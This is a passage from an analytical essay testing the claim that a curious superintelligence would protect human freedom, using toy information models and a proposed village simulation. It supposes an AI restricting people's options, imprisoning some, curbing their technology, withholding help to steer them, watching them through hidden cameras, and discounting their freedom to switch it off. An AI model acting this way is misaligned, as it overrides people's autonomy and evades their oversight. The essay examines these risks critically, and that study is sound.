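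One reward is a count bonus, which shrinks each time the agent sees the same thing. The display can keep showing four combinations of digit and colour, while the dark machine shows almost nothing but zeros, which soon earn very little. If the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more, it always does best by choosing play. A reward for surprise also leads it to choose play. So does a reward for its own empowerment, because pressing the buttons changes the display.

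An AI with one of these rewards might fill a town with flashing signs and have everyone wear randomly chosen costumes. Total information gained is a safer reward. Viteri and colleagues prove that it always favours the better explorer when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent doesn't discount later information. The second premise depends on a reward of that kind.

It also needs the AI's curiosity to last. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* allows the weight on the curiosity reward to shrink over time, which is useful if an engineer wants the agent to finish exploring and do its job. If the weight halved every year, then after ten years the agent would value what it learned from watching people about a thousandth as much, however inventive they had become.

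As for the third premise, people are a rich source only to an observer that looks at them on the right scale and doesn't already understand them. The simulated agent that preferred lifelike spheres to random ones lost interest as it learned to predict them. *AI Futures* seems unsure about this premise too. Early drafts at the end of the essay say that most superintelligences would probably find people too boring, and that a friendly one would be a rare exception.

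### More options and more to learn

The fourth premise matters most for human freedom, and it seems to hold in a simple model. The model varies the number of activities the free resident can choose from. She still picks her favourite with probability 0.7, divides the other 0.3 evenly among the rest, and changes her favourite every 30 days.

| Activities on the list | Her daily unpredictability | What each new favourite teaches | Daily unpredictability if she has to obey a die | What each new weekly timetable teaches |
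|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 7 bits |
| 4 | 1.36 bits | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 14 bits |
| 8 | 1.72 bits | 2.81 bits | 3 bits | 21 bits |
| 16 | 2.05 bits | 3.91 bits | 4 bits | 28 bits |

A longer list makes her less predictable and gives the AI more to learn about her. With only two activities, the AI learns nothing when her favourite changes, because the new favourite must be the other one. So an AI that had already decided to let her choose would gain by lengthening the list.

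The difficulty is in the last two columns, where someone else picks her activities from the same list, either by rolling a die every day or by drawing up a random timetable every week. A longer list makes these assigned activities more informative too, and in every row they are more informative than the free resident's. So the AI has a reason to want many activities in the world, but not to let her choose among them.

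Two extreme cases show that a person can have either choice or unpredictability without the other. The neighbour who gardens every day by choice has 2 bits of choice and 0 bits of unpredictability, while the resident who has to obey a four-sided die has 0 bits of choice and 2 bits of unpredictability.

Now suppose an AI controls both their lives. It could give the neighbour eight activities instead of four, which would raise his choice to 3 bits, or lock every door except the one to the garden, which would reduce his choice to zero. The AI would see him garden either way, just as it did before, so an AI that cares only about what it observes has no preference among the three cases. The cost of heating the library would be enough reason to lock the library door. The AI could get another bit a day from the other resident by giving her an eight-sided die, but she would be as unfree as before.

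An AI rewarded for learning wouldn't value the die, since it can't learn anything from the rolls, but it also wouldn't value the neighbour's unused options.

The Fae Initiative does want those options protected, and points out that most people like having more options than they use. In *AI Futures*, conservative communities can likewise restrict their own freedoms, as long as they leave other people's alone. But the Initiative also treats stagnation as ethically negative, and the AIs in *AI Futures* run an economic system that encourages people to be unique. An AI that valued autonomy would leave the neighbour free to garden for forty years, while one that valued novelty would gently press him to take up something else.

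### A whole society over a long time

The best reply to these examples is that one person is too small a sample. The neighbour may never do anything new, but over centuries a society in which everyone can choose might still produce more to learn than one in which an authority chooses for them.

There are good reasons to think so. An authority can schedule only activities it already knows, while a free person can invent new ones. People can also combine one another's inventions. Ten inventions make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of inventions roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs will be useless, but nobody knows which until someone tries them. The Fae Initiative cites Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who argue that great discoveries often depend on stepping stones that nobody aiming at the discovery would have picked.

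For the same reason, an authority that restricts people can't tell what it is losing. *AI Futures* gives the example of Alan Turing, a founder of computer science whom the British state prosecuted for homosexuality. It suggests that the world might be richer today if people had left him alone to continue his work.

The historical evidence on whether freedom helps science is mixed. The Soviet Union banned the study of genetics for years because it conflicted with the theories of Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, and Soviet biology fell far behind. But the Soviet Union also launched the first satellite. Sergei Korolev, who led that work, had earlier been a prisoner in the Gulag, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a successful bomber while imprisoned. Comparing free and unfree countries today wouldn't settle the question either, because free countries also tend to be richer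 and can spend more on laboratories.

The hide-and-seek experiment, in which less varied surroundings led to fewer strategies, comes closer to a controlled test. But it is better evidence for giving people varied materials and problems than for letting them leave.

Even if the reply is right about societies, it gives a curious AI little reason to protect individuals. If an AI learned 1,000 bits a year from a million people, the average person would supply a thousandth of a bit a year. The AI could imprison a few thousand of them for its own convenience and lose very little information. It would also have no reason to protect every freedom equally. The freedom to experiment, publish and trade produces discoveries, but the freedom to refuse an order or switch the AI off may produce very few.

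### An AI that has everything it needs

The fifth premise is based on the "fear of scarcity". According to this argument, people restrict one another because they have always had to compete for land, food and labour. An AI could get energy from the sun and materials from asteroids, and it wouldn't need human workers. It wouldn't see people as a threat either, because they are slower and make more mistakes than it does.

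An AI with abundant resources would give up less by leaving people alone. But an AI that always wants more information can always use more matter to get it. Scott Alexander's objections in Astral Codex Ten to Musk's plan also apply here. Even with abundant resources, the AI would have a reason to experiment on people, because it could answer some questions about them only by studying them.

*AI Futures* also gives a reason for restricting people that is unrelated to scarcity. It measures danger by multiplying the error rate of whoever is in charge by the power of their technology. Suppose people make mistakes 5 per cent of the time and the AI 0.5 per cent of the time, and both have technology with a power of 100. The danger is 5 with people in charge and 0.5 with the AI. To make people as safe as itself, the AI would have to cut the power of their technology by nine-tenths. It might especially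 want to stop them building another AI. The author hopes that a friendly AI would keep less friendly ones from filling a power vacuum, and it could hardly do that while letting people build whatever they liked.

*A positive AI future vision*, a later sketch of the 2050s, describes people choosing among three kinds of world. In the Advanced worlds, AIs lead and people advise them on human preferences. In the Basic worlds, people lead and AIs advise. In the Continue worlds, people go on without independent AIs. Nobody has to join an Advanced world. Those who do have a great deal of freedom in their private lives and are expected to have the highest standard of living, but they have handed over government to the AIs. An AI that wanted more people to join could make the other worlds less attractive by withholding help.

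### Watching people who know they are watched

A curious AI can learn from people only by observing them, but people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. The Fae Initiative argues that people without enough privacy censor themselves and conform, and in the later sketch it calls privacy essential to an interesting world. It cites no studies of how surveillance changes behaviour, but the idea is plausible.

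A small calculation shows how much privacy this argument would give people. Suppose they would do 10 bits' worth of new things a day if nobody watched, and that they hold back in proportion to how much of the day the AI watches:

| Share of the day the AI watches | New things people do | What the AI sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| 25% | 7.5 bits | 1.9 bits |
| 50% | 5 bits | 2.5 bits |
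| 75% | 2.5 bits | 1.9 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The AI learns most by leaving people alone for half the day, but only if they know when it is watching. If it could hide its cameras, people would still do 10 bits' worth of new things, and it would see all of them. Curiosity therefore gives the AI a reason to watch people secretly rather than give them privacy.

The justice system in *A positive AI future vision* creates a second conflict. When someone reduces another person's autonomy, the AI arranges compensation and gives the offender quick feedback. Offences can include excessive gossip and making someone self-conscious with unwanted attention. To respond quickly to gossip, the AI would have to listen to private conversations. It could instead wait for victims to complain, but people often don't know that others are gossiping about them.

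### An experiment

Researchers could test the fourth premise in a simulation by giving a curious agent control over how many options other agents have. The simulation could be a village of twenty residents who gather materials, make tools and trade. The residents should be able to learn and have their own goals, so that they can discover techniques nobody programmed. Each morning the curious agent decides how many of sixteen activities each resident may choose from. It can also make any resident follow a timetable or the roll of a die.

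The agent would receive no reward for the residents' welfare. The researchers would calculate each resident's empowerment separately and keep the figure out of the agent's observations and its reward. They would then compare agents with different motives:

- prediction error
- novelty, measured by how rarely the agent has seen something
- information gain
- learning progress since a running average of past models
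- the residents' empowerment, to check that an agent in this village can learn to leave options open
- no reward at all, so that the agent sets the options at random

The hypothesis predicts that an agent rewarded for information gain or learning progress will leave residents more options than the random agent does, and will leave the most options to residents who invent things. The formulas for the four sources suggest that an agent rewarded for prediction error will hand out dice instead.

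The village should also contain the temptations that have misled curious agents before. One would be a lively display like the one in the alarm machine. Another would be timetables written by outsiders, which would let the agent learn from residents without giving them a choice. Keeping each option open should use a little of the agent's computing time, since an agent that keeps options open only when doing so takes no resources would soon close them in the real world.

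Some residents should have settled habits, like the neighbour who gardens. If the agent left options open for inventors but closed them for everyone else, the premise would hold for societies but not for many of the people in them. The researchers should also keep the simulation running long after the agent's predictions stop improving, to see whether the agent starts locking doors.

An experiment could test the conflict over privacy with a lamp that lights up whenever the agent is watching. Residents would try fewer new things while the lamp was on. In one version the agent could turn the lamp off only by looking away, while in another it could disconnect the lamp and keep watching.

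One run in one village would prove little, because Gruaz and colleagues found that the ranking of their six rewards depended heavily on the environment. The researchers should generate many villages with different layouts, amounts of randomness and numbers of residents. They should also vary how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, because information from a free resident arrives slowly. An agent might leave the doors open only because it hadn't yet learned what it could gain by closing them, so in the smallest villages the researchers could follow Viteri and colleagues and calculate the best policy for each reward exactly.

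If the agent protected the residents' options, the next step would be to replace some residents with human volunteers in an online building game. People would invent things that simulated residents couldn't, which would give the hypothesis a better chance of holding. But the volunteers would have to be free to quit, so the agent would never have the complete power over them that a superintelligence might have over everyone.
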